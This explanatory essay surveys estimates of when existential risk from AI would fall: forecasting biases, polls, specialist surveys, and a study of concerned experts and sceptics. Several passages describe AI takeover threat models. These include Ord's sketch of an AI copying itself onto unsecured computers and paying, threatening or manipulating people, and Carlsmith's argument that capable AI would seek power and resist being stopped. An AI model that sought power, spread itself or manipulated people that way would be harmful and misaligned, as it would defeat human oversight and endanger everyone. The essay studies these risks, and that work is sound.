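If AI forecasters made the same mistake as people who underestimate floods, their long-range answers would be too low given their own views of the annual risk. Someone who believes in a steady annual risk of 0.2% should answer about 14% for the next 75 years, but might well answer 5%. The comparison is loose, though, because the flood participants had an annual figure and accumulated it incorrectly, while most AI forecasters probably have no annual figure in mind. They probably judge the whole scenario at once, as the ordinary forecasters seem to have done with Assad.

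Dividing a period into parts could instead raise the total. Psychologists have often found that people's separate estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole, because each part brings to mind possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked. If this happens with periods of time, a panel that gives 10% for the years up to 2100 might give 6% for the years up to 2050 and 7% for 2051 to 2100. The panels avoid this problem by asking for cumulative probabilities, in which each answer includes the earlier years.

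The 2022 tournament allows a rough check of whether forecasts for separate causes, rather than separate periods, add up to more than the forecast for the whole. The superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe by 2100 were 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.13% from AI, 1.8% from diseases and 0.05% from natural disasters such as asteroids. These add up to about 8%, which is less than the 9.05% they gave when asked separately about a catastrophe from any cause. This is weak evidence, since medians need not add up and the total also covers causes that the tournament left out.

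Rewards can also distort long-range forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines events that can happen at any time before a deadline. If the event happens, the question is settled that day, but if it doesn't, the forecaster has to wait until the deadline for a score. A forecaster who cares less about later rewards will therefore give extra weight to the event happening.

The effect could be large over a century. Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening by 2100, would expect it around 2060 if it came, and values a reward 3% less for each year of waiting. The forecast would be scored around 2060 if the catastrophe happened and in 2100 if it didn't, and the earlier score would be worth about 3.3 times as much to the forecaster. Under the usual scoring rules, which reward honesty when all scores arrive together, this forecaster does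 best by reporting 27%. The same impatience would hardly change a forecast for 2030, so the bias would also make forecasts rise too fast as the deadline moves later. The 2022 tournament largely avoided this because, for dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, which they could score without waiting.

### Polls of the public

In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50. It estimated that 9% of the population considered this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer.

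The public therefore responds to the length of the period when a poll asks about two periods. The results don't show how strongly, because 9% and 22% are shares of people, not probabilities. Someone who believes in a steady annual risk of 0.5% would put the chance at about 5% in 10 years and 22% in 50, and might call only the 50-year risk "moderately likely". Many people could give different answers for the two periods in this way while assuming the same annual risk.

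In an earlier YouGov poll that set no time limit, 17% called extinction caused by AI "very likely" and another 27% "somewhat likely", for a total of 44%. Rethink Priorities points out that some of these people may have been thinking of the very distant future. It also estimated that 67% of adults think it at least moderately likely that AI will ultimately become more intelligent than people, so many of them could expect the danger to come after 50 years. But "somewhat likely" is a milder phrase than "moderately likely", and the two polls offered different sets of answers, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 22% and 44% comes from the time limit.

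A high share on a question with no time limit also doesn't mean the public sees AI as the main threat. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, without naming a period, about 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

### Comparing figures from different surveys

Two surveys of AI risk specialists show how misleading such comparisons can be. In August 2020 Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent a shorter survey to about 117 people at several of the same organisations, and 44 replied.

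Bensinger asked, without setting a time limit, how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was, both at any time and within 50 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports medians of about 10% at any time and 5% within 50 years, with individual estimates ranging from 0.1% to 100%.

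Participants in the Carlier survey answered for both periods, and their mean estimate was 12% within 50 years and 23% with no time limit. If they took the question literally, roughly half of the average estimated risk falls within the first 50 years. The difference is much larger between Bensinger's 30% and the 50-year figure of 5%, and those two numbers alone could suggest that specialists place most of the danger more than 50 years away.

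The gap between the two no-limit answers needs another explanation, and the difference in definitions doesn't provide one. The Carlier survey's question was broader than Bensinger's and should have drawn higher answers, but it drew lower ones. It counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes deliberate misuse, which Bensinger's question leaves out, and even a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. In replies to readers of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the researchers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases but were unsure whether participants had understood this.

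The two surveys differ partly because of who replied. Five of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey were his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI, and their mean answer was 80%. In the Carlier survey, only one of 43 came from the institute. Without the institute's staff and the people who gave no affiliation, Bensinger's mean falls to 28%, not far above the Carlier survey's 23%. The medians remain far apart, at 26% and 10%.

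The answer format may explain some of the rest. Bensinger let people write any probability. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list that started at 0.0001%, with fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger suspects that such a list makes low answers seem normal.

The same problem affects any table that collects estimates from different people. Hadshar lists several figures for extinction or existential catastrophe from AI beside the tournament's results. For 2070, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave 5% and the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, gave 5.8%. For 2100, the forecasting website Metaculus gave 1.9%. For 2120, estimates ranged from Fodor's 0.0005% to Ord's 10%. If these figures were read as one curve, the cumulative probability would fall between 2070 and 2100, which is impossible.

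Researchers also tend to pair short periods with milder outcomes and long periods with graver ones. The survey described by the University of Queensland used a threshold of a million deaths and looked only five years ahead. According to MIT Sloan, this was near enough for experts to make grounded assessments and far enough to capture emerging risks. Studies of extinction usually look ahead decades or a century. Comparing these studies can therefore make the risk seem to shrink as the period gets longer.

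## The view that most of the risk falls this century

The view that most of the risk from AI falls this century is about the timing of the risk, not its size. Someone who puts the risk at 1% by 2100 and 1.2% with no time limit holds this view. Someone who puts it at 20% by 2100 and 60% with no time limit does not, even though they are far more worried about the coming decades.

The best-known supporters of the view do give high estimates, because the usual argument for it is also an argument that the danger is serious. It has four premises:

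1. AI far more capable than humans will probably exist within decades.
2. By default, its goals may not match ours.
3. Such a system could take control of the world soon after it exists.
4. Whatever happens then settles the matter for good, so later centuries carry little risk.

### Why supporters accept the premises

Several forecasts predict advanced AI within decades. For example, AI Impacts gives a date of 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasters have tended to move their dates earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute note in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in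 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

The worry about goals comes from how companies make AI systems. In Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares argues that developers grow these systems rather than craft them. Developers adjust a system in training until it behaves well, but they don't write its goals, and its good behaviour may not carry over to situations where it has real power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable system that plans ahead would have a reason to seek power even if nobody wanted it to.

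Such a system would also resist attempts to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord sketches how an AI without a body might gain control. It could copy itself onto millions of unsecured computers, then pay, threaten or persuade people to act for it. He notes that Hitler and Stalin each started as one person and came to control a large part of the world's military power, mostly by manipulating others. Carlsmith's argument doesn't need one system to do all this, or to do it suddenly, because power-seeking by many systems could add up to the same result.

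On this view, the matter is then settled in one of two ways. AI may take control permanently, in which case humans cannot lose it again. If humans instead keep control, they might use AI systems they trust to guard against any they don't, and build institutions that keep the danger low. Ord calls this safe position "existential security". It settles the matter only if the protection lasts, which critics of the view doubt.

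### Estimates with a calendar deadline

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The organisers did not specify AI as the cause, and one attendee wrote that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

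Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another said they would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even without humans as they exist today.

Among the same people, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

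These figures come from a single community. People who think existential risk is low rarely make a career of reducing it, and people who expect AGI to take a century have less reason to work on AI safety now. One critic added that the invitations favoured one school of thought, which represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field, and that some attendees had read influential memos before answering. The organisers accepted much of the point about invitations but doubted that the memos had much effect. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave 5% for the next 100 years, a fifth of the attendees' median, which covered a shorter period.

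Even without this bias, the summit figures couldn't show that most of the risk falls this century, because the organisers didn't ask about any later date. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next 100 years at about 1 in 10. He combined a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity in that time with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The 50% was in line with surveys of AI experts and the public at the time.

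In the earlier example of uncertain arrival, the technology is certain to arrive eventually and carries a 20% risk whenever it does. If the chance of arrival within the century is 50%, the 100-year risk is 10%, or half the total. If the chance is 90%, the 100-year risk is 18%, or nine-tenths of the total. On this reasoning, "most of the risk" is accurate only for people who are fairly confident that the technology will arrive this century.

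Ord's estimates for all dangers together, including AI, suggest a longer period of risk. Aird's (2020) database of such estimates lists Ord as giving about a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, and about a 1 in 2 chance that humanity avoids every such catastrophe and fulfils its potential. The all-time risk is then at most 1 in 2, since humanity might also avoid catastrophe and still fall short of its potential. If it is exactly 1 in 2, only a third of it falls in the first century. If humanity got through that century without a catastrophe, it would still face a 40% chance of one later, equivalent to almost three more centuries at 1 in 6 each.

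In Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes the present, meaning the few centuries around now, as "perhaps the most dangerous time that there will ever be". A risk of 1 in 6 per century cannot last long, because humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten such centuries. Either a catastrophe ends the period or people reduce the risk. This is a good reason to expect the period to be short compared with the rest of a long future, but it does not show that the period will end by 2100.

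Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. Aird suggests in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that even this may be too confident, since existential risk estimates could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

Supporters also have to explain why one of the first centuries of a possibly very long future should be so important. The philosopher William MacAskill, who put the existential risk this century at about 1%, objected that humanity might last a million centuries, in which case the chance that this one is the most important would be about one in a million before considering any evidence. Ord replies that some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct this century, for example, no later century can be the most important. If every century that begins without such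 an event has the same unknown chance of one, the event is most likely to come in the first century and less likely to come in each later one, because it may already have happened.

Ord puts a number on this with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened from how long it has failed to happen. He measures that time in human lives. About 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so the rule gives a chance of roughly 1 in 20 that the decisive event happens in our time. The result depends heavily on the unit. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and applying the rule to centuries gives only about 1 in 2,000. Ord also concedes that the rule gives strange results for the past, since it implies that the decisive event should almost certainly have happened long ago. His better reply is that MacAskill's starting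 point would nearly rule out extinction this century, before anyone examined the dangers, because of a guess about how long humanity will last. The case that most of the risk falls this century therefore has to come from evidence about AI itself.

Carlsmith chose a nearer deadline, 2070, so that readers would keep in mind that they or their children should live to see whether the argument is right. For a catastrophe to count, several things must happen by then:

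- AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks become feasible to build, and people have strong incentives to build them.
- Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy.
- Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion worth.
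- Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and this amounts to an existential catastrophe.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The estimate excludes other dangers from AI, such as deliberate misuse by people who remain in control. A later deadline could only raise the probability.

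Carlsmith adds that the main arguments don't depend on a particular date. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapts his premises and replaces 2070 with "the not-too-distant future". This makes the argument more general, but it now supports a claim about this century only if combined with a forecast of when the technology will arrive.

### Estimates that start from an event

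In 2023, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. AI takeover accounts for 22 percentage points of this. Another 9 points come from most people dying for other reasons, such as more destructive wars, and 15 from failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. More than half of the total therefore comes from disasters in which AI speeds up change without taking control, and Christiano would not describe all of these as "from AI".

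He expects almost all the takeover risk to fall within those ten years, which is the most direct support in any of these estimates for the claim that the outcome is decided early. Of the 22 percentage points, 15 are for takeovers by systems that people build, and 7 are for takeovers by smarter systems that AI builds later. But he expects the risk to fade early partly because he expects people to work to prevent a takeover. Without that work, he would put the risk from systems built by humans at about 50%. If nobody ever did it, he would put the probability of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%.

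Christiano warns that his numbers are very rough and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. His estimates also aren't tied to calendar dates, because the ten-year period they cover starts whenever the technology arrives.

In 2026 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of an AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. That is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 4.2%, which would build up to about 96% by 2100 if it continued. Anyone who accepts the 35% but expects a much lower total by 2100 must think that the annual risk will fall steeply after the first decade. In 2020 Shlegeris had given 50%, apparently for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, with no time limit. The two figures may not be comparable, because his views may have changed in six years, but together they would place most of the risk in the decade after 2026.

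An AI takeover might not kill everyone, and extinction could come long afterwards. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, there is around a 25% chance that this causes human extinction within 300 years. He expects about half of the people now alive to die, averaged over all the ways a takeover might go. He attributes most of the extinction risk to AI systems expanding industry until Earth is uninhabitable. But keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the systems' eventual resources, so systems that cared about humans even slightly might do it. One reader replied that even slight concern is unlikely, with a probability of at most 10–15%.

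Shlegeris says he mostly agrees with Greenblatt's analysis. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of about 9% that AI takes over within ten years and then causes extinction. But if the takeover came in 2036, Greenblatt's period would run until 2336. Someone who accepts both figures should therefore give 35% for a takeover by 2036, but perhaps much less than 9% for extinction by then, depending on how quickly the deaths followed. The chance of extinction within 100 years should be higher than the chance by 2036, though some of the 9% might still fall outside the limit. The same person can seem to place the danger in the next decade or partly in later centuries, depending on whether the question is about loss of control or extinction.

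| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, median | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years from 2020 | 10% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Christiano | Irreversibly ruined future | 10 years from AI that makes human labour obsolete | 46% |
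| Shlegeris | AI takeover | 10 years from 2026 | 35% |
| Greenblatt | Extinction, assuming an AI takeover | 300 years from the takeover | 25% |

### Why some supporters give no date

Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans, but they decline to say when that will happen. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls" and regard the date as a hard call. They compare the case to that of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. When he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

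Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chess in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He cannot predict how someone will lose to Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, but he can predict that they will lose. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he applies the idea to timing with a joke law that the minimum IQ required to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, people who didn't know today's minimum could tell only that the problem was getting worse, not when the disaster would happen.

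It is reasonable to be more confident about an outcome than about its date. But the chess comparison works only if AI and humans are opponents, which the premise about goals has to establish. Chess players can also learn from many past games against computers, while nobody has any experience of superintelligence. Yudkowsky considers this part of the danger, because scientists usually learn from failed attempts and humanity might not survive a failed attempt at superintelligence.

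A forecast without a date is also hard to test. If nobody has built superintelligence by 2100, the claim that building it kills everyone will be neither confirmed nor refuted. The claim also doesn't imply a particular probability for this century. Soares wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Someone who agreed with him about the danger, but expected a ban to succeed and last, could consistently put the risk by 2100 close to zero. The claim supports the view that most of the risk falls this century only when combined with a separate forecast that someone will build superintelligence by 2100.

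### Whether the view only reflects short timelines

An obvious objection is that supporters are merely extrapolating from a belief that advanced AI will arrive within a few years, so if their timelines are wrong, their view of the risk is wrong too.

Some people have seen AI as dangerous without expecting it soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes Yudkowsky saying in 2009 that people would build self-improving AI at some point in the next "one to ten decades", or between 2019 and 2109. Ord put the risk at 10% while giving only an even chance that smarter-than-human AI would arrive within 100 years.

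At the 2026 summit, attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in estimates. The estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and most of that disagreement must come from something else, such as how hard attendees think it is to give AI the right goals.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Every attendee gave a date between 2027 and 2045 for a 50% chance of AGI, which leaves at least 55 years before 2100. Differences within such a narrow range should hardly affect the risk by 2100, whatever people believe about AI. A fair test would include people who are worried about AI but expect AGI in 2150, and very few such people would have attended.

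The objection does succeed against the claim about timing. When people who think AI is dangerous expect the danger to come depends largely on when they expect AI to arrive, though expecting it soon doesn't commit anyone to thinking it dangerous. Even people known for short timelines allow for a long wait. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence, with a 10% chance that it would come later or not at all. If superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, as much as a tenth of the risk in such a forecast could come after 2195, in addition to any risk between 2100 and 2195. A supporter who came to expect superintelligence only in the 2200s would have to give up the claim that most of the risk falls this century, but could still think superintelligence just as likely to end in disaster.

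## The view that most of the risk lies after 2100

People who expect advanced AI to arrive in the 2200s place most of the risk after 2100. The sceptical group in the 2023 study also placed most of the risk after 2100, but they expected the technology to arrive this century and most of the harm to come much later. Their median probability that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains will exist by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

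### How the study worked

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction and barely influenced each other. Some readers suspected that they hadn't talked for long enough. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. The economist Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the study, describes a wider purpose for such work in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says policy debates assume that these risks are big enough to matter, but people rarely state the beliefs they start from.

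The organisers chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To recruit this group, the organisers started with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

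Participants argued on a private forum. They also had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group, in which each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

All this changed the forecasts very little. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to the danger. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they disagree. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December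 2025.

The organisers picked people who disagreed, so the medians don't represent superforecasters or AI safety researchers in general. Each group was also small enough that one or two different recruits could have moved its median noticeably.

### A thousand years in three periods

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer time. The resulting survey listed six harms. The first three were extinction caused deliberately by people using AI, intentionally by AI, or accidentally by AI. The fourth was a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level. In the last two, typical well-being falls below 4 out of 10, either because people use AI to do great harm (by running a global surveillance state, for example) or because AI lowers well-being without anyone directing it to.

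The table shows each group's median probability that at least one of these harms happens in each period, and the annual risk that probability implies.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptical group | Annual risk, concerned | Annual risk, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.047% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.035% |
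| None of them within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% | | |

The concerned group's medians place about nine-tenths of the probability before 2100, and the sceptics' place about a fifth there.

The totals of 40% and 30% come from the last row: if there is a 70% chance that none of the harms happens, there is a 30% chance that at least one does. But the sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, not 30%. As with the 2026 panel, each median can come from a different person, so this doesn't mean that any sceptic made a mistake. Three invented forecasters show how the medians can add up to too much:

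| Forecaster | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 12% | 10% | 70% |
| B | 2% | 3% | 25% | 70% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 20% | 35% |
| Median | 8% | 12% | 20% | 70% |

Each forecaster's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 110%, close to the sceptics' 109.6%. The wording may also have helped push the sceptics' total above 100%. If well-being collapsed in 2090, recovered, and collapsed again in 2150, a literal reader would count a harm in both periods.

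Any estimate of the annual risk after 2100 must allow for the chance that a harm has already happened. The sceptics' medians imply a 92.4% chance of reaching 2100 without one. Their 12% chance of a harm in the following century is 13% of 92.4%, which is equivalent to an annual risk of about 0.14%. The same calculation gives an annual risk of 0.035% after 2200.

The sceptics' annual risk therefore rises by about a third after 2100 and then falls to a quarter of its peak. Scaling their three medians down to fit the 30% total lowers the annual risks to about 0.08%, 0.10% and 0.024%, but the pattern is the same. The date of the fall is uncertain because the last figure is an average over 823 years. If the annual risk stayed at 0.14% until about 2400 and then disappeared, the probability for the whole period would still be 20%.

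During the project, a member of the concerned group guessed that their own side saw this century as unusually dangerous, while the sceptics expected a fairly constant risk for several centuries. The medians fit this guess quite well up to 2200. Judging by the medians, the sceptics are also more pessimistic than the concerned group about the period after 2100. Their annual risk is three times as high from 2100 to 2200, and more than 15 times as high in the centuries after that.

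### Why the harm would come late

Many of the sceptics' reasons concern the delay between building powerful AI and AI gaining great power in the world. Even if AI beats people in 95% of economically relevant domains, some tasks in the other 5% may be essential. The sceptics compared this with self-driving cars, which have struggled with a "long tail" of situations that human drivers can handle.

The sceptics also expected physical abilities to lag behind mental ones. Roboticists have long observed that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easier for machines than tasks people do without thinking, such as picking up a cup. This is known as Moravec's paradox. An AI taking control of mines, farms and factories would need machines to run them. Some sceptics doubted that training on text could take AI much further. Two said they would change their minds about the speed of progress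 if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.

Even a finished technology takes time to spread, because people stay attached to what they already use and companies have to adapt and test products. James, a sceptic quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues (all participants' names are pseudonyms), would view the risk very differently for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. James thought that superintelligent AI would take longer to build than people think, that it would then take more time to develop the wrong goals, and that finally "it would take a long time to try to kill all the humans".

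The concerned group replied that AI could shorten all these delays. AI wouldn't need robots if people acted for it, as in Ord's sketch of a takeover. Once AI could do AI research, companies could run many copies of it cheaply, which would speed up progress. Kim, a sceptic, objected that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing an explosion. For example, trucks carry truck parts, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Dean, another sceptic, pointed out that new data centres and chip factories take years to build, even if an AI has designed them.

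This dispute produced one of the sharpest differences in the study. The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics' median was 2%. The highest estimate among the sceptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%. AI's rapid progress since 2023 has so far counted more against the sceptics' doubts about what AI can learn than against their expectation of slow adoption.

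The sceptics also thought that people might build powerful AI and then hold it back, because of cost, coordinated decisions or some other reason. Their median probability that this will be the situation in 2100 was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Holding AI back can postpone the danger without removing it. For example, if governments restrict a system in 2100 and their successors lift the restrictions in 2150, any resulting catastrophe would come after 2100.

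### Why killing everyone would be hard

Several sceptics thought extinction would be far harder to cause than a disaster that kills most people. One thought that an all-out nuclear war with today's weapons would probably kill 60% of humanity but was unlikely to kill 99.99%. Another mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian city of nearly 10,000 people that can be reached only by air or sea. A third estimated that more than 7 million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming and could survive the collapse of the rest of the world. A virus that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about 8 million survivors, eight times the study's population threshold for a collapse.

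They also doubted that AI would have a reason to kill every last human. One wrote that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Kim saw a tension in the usual story, because an AI weak enough to feel threatened by humans might fail to exterminate them, while one strong enough to succeed would have little need to.

The concerned group thought a superintelligent AI would find ways to cause human extinction that people cannot think of. They thought it might also kill everyone unintentionally, by using up the resources people need to survive.

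In one exchange, participants nearly identified what this part of the disagreement depends on. Pascal, from the concerned group, asked whether the sceptics would worry more if AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. The sceptics Flint and Claire agreed that this might matter. Pascal then suggested that AI probably could not do it with so few resources after raising economic growth to 15% a year for 30 years, unless it also invented radically new technologies. Pascal thought it fairly likely that AI could do so after more than 30 years of 30% growth.

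Pascal's comparison helps explain why people with different views of growth expect the danger in different centuries. Thirty years of 30% annual growth would make the economy about 2,600 times as large. At 3% a year, the same expansion would take about 270 years and end near 2300. A sceptic who accepts Pascal's reasoning but expects ordinary growth should expect extinction to become easy to cause only in the distant future.

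But the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the disagreement about this century. When the organisers asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, while the concerned group gave 32%.

A slow extinction could also begin before 2100 and end after it. A sceptic called Blake pointed out that an AI that never dies might be in no hurry, and could make people sterile instead of killing them. A moderator answered that an AI seeking as many resources as possible would have reasons to hurry, because the expansion of the universe puts some resources out of reach every year and humans might build a rival.

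The study's definition of collapse made such cases harder to date. One sceptic raised their estimate for 2100 after noticing that it should include a disaster this century that made extinction in 2120 or 2220 nearly certain. They later lowered it again, partly because they worked out that an economy small enough to count as collapsed would mean at least 85% of the population had died.

### Time for people to respond

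The sceptics expected slow change to give people time to defend themselves. James compared society to an immune system because people react if AI causes harm, and they can use other AI systems to look for dangerous ones. Participants also noted that regulators had slowed down self-driving cars and that governments were already paying attention to chatbots. On this view, a catastrophe requires a long series of failures. For example, if each of six necessary steps has a 30% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all six happening is less than 0.1%.

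Members of the concerned group reversed this argument, saying that survival requires a long series of successes. Regulation often comes only after an accident, and companies have strong incentives to take risks. They added that the world has come close to nuclear war several times despite decades of effort to prevent it.

Better defences would lower the risk in any century, so they cannot explain why the sceptics expect the annual risk to rise after 2100. That expectation depends on the arguments for delay. Defences that improve over time could help to explain why the sceptics expect the risk to fall again after 2200.

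In one of the calls, Wesley, from the concerned group, pressed Blake on whether a low estimate for this century was consistent with Blake's other views. Blake agreed that AI might become far more capable than people and that present safeguards didn't seem sufficient, but put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at roughly one in a thousand. Blake replied that the world is complex and the period very short, and compared predicting extinction by 2100 to predicting that a speeding car will crash "between mile marker 1 and 1.1". Blake also suspected that people choose 2100 because it is about one human lifetime away.

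Wesley replied, "Why does the complexity save you?" Unexpected events can make things worse as well as better. This is a good objection to the claim that complexity makes AI safe, but it is weaker against the claim that most of the risk lies after 2100. Each extra step that takes time can delay a catastrophe past 2100, even if it doesn't make the catastrophe less likely in the end.

### Why the sceptics chose 2450

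Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, about 350 years after the date by which they were 90% confident that powerful AI would exist.

To meet the question's standard, AI would need at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. An AI system that ran most of the economy would not meet this standard if it still had to obey human laws and people could switch it off. The arguments about the remaining 5% of tasks, robots, adoption and regulation are all reasons to think this standard is much harder to meet than the one for powerful AI.

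The median date of 2450 also depends on how the sceptics were divided over whether displacement would happen at all, so it is not a precise forecast. Three of the 11 answered "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that they thought displacement less than 50% likely at any time. One gave no answer, and the median is that of the other ten, presumably with "never" counted as later than any date.

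About half of the probability in the sceptics' three periods falls before 2200, some 250 years before that date. This timing makes sense because they weren't mainly afraid of AI taking power. The largest single item in their forecasts for harm by 2100, at 4%, was low well-being caused by people who deliberately use AI to do harm. A government can cause such harm by using AI to run a surveillance state while humans are still the main force in the world.

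### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed a fuller argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their sense of "normal" includes technologies that transformed society, such as electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI research, the creation of useful products, and the adoption of those products, and argue that each stage has its own limits on speed. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for the same reason, and to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

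Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Humans dominate other species largely because humans have technology, and AI will make the people who use it more capable too. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI acting alone could greatly outperform people using AI at tasks such as predicting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. People could keep control with methods familiar from other technologies, such as audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs, without having to give an AI perfect values.

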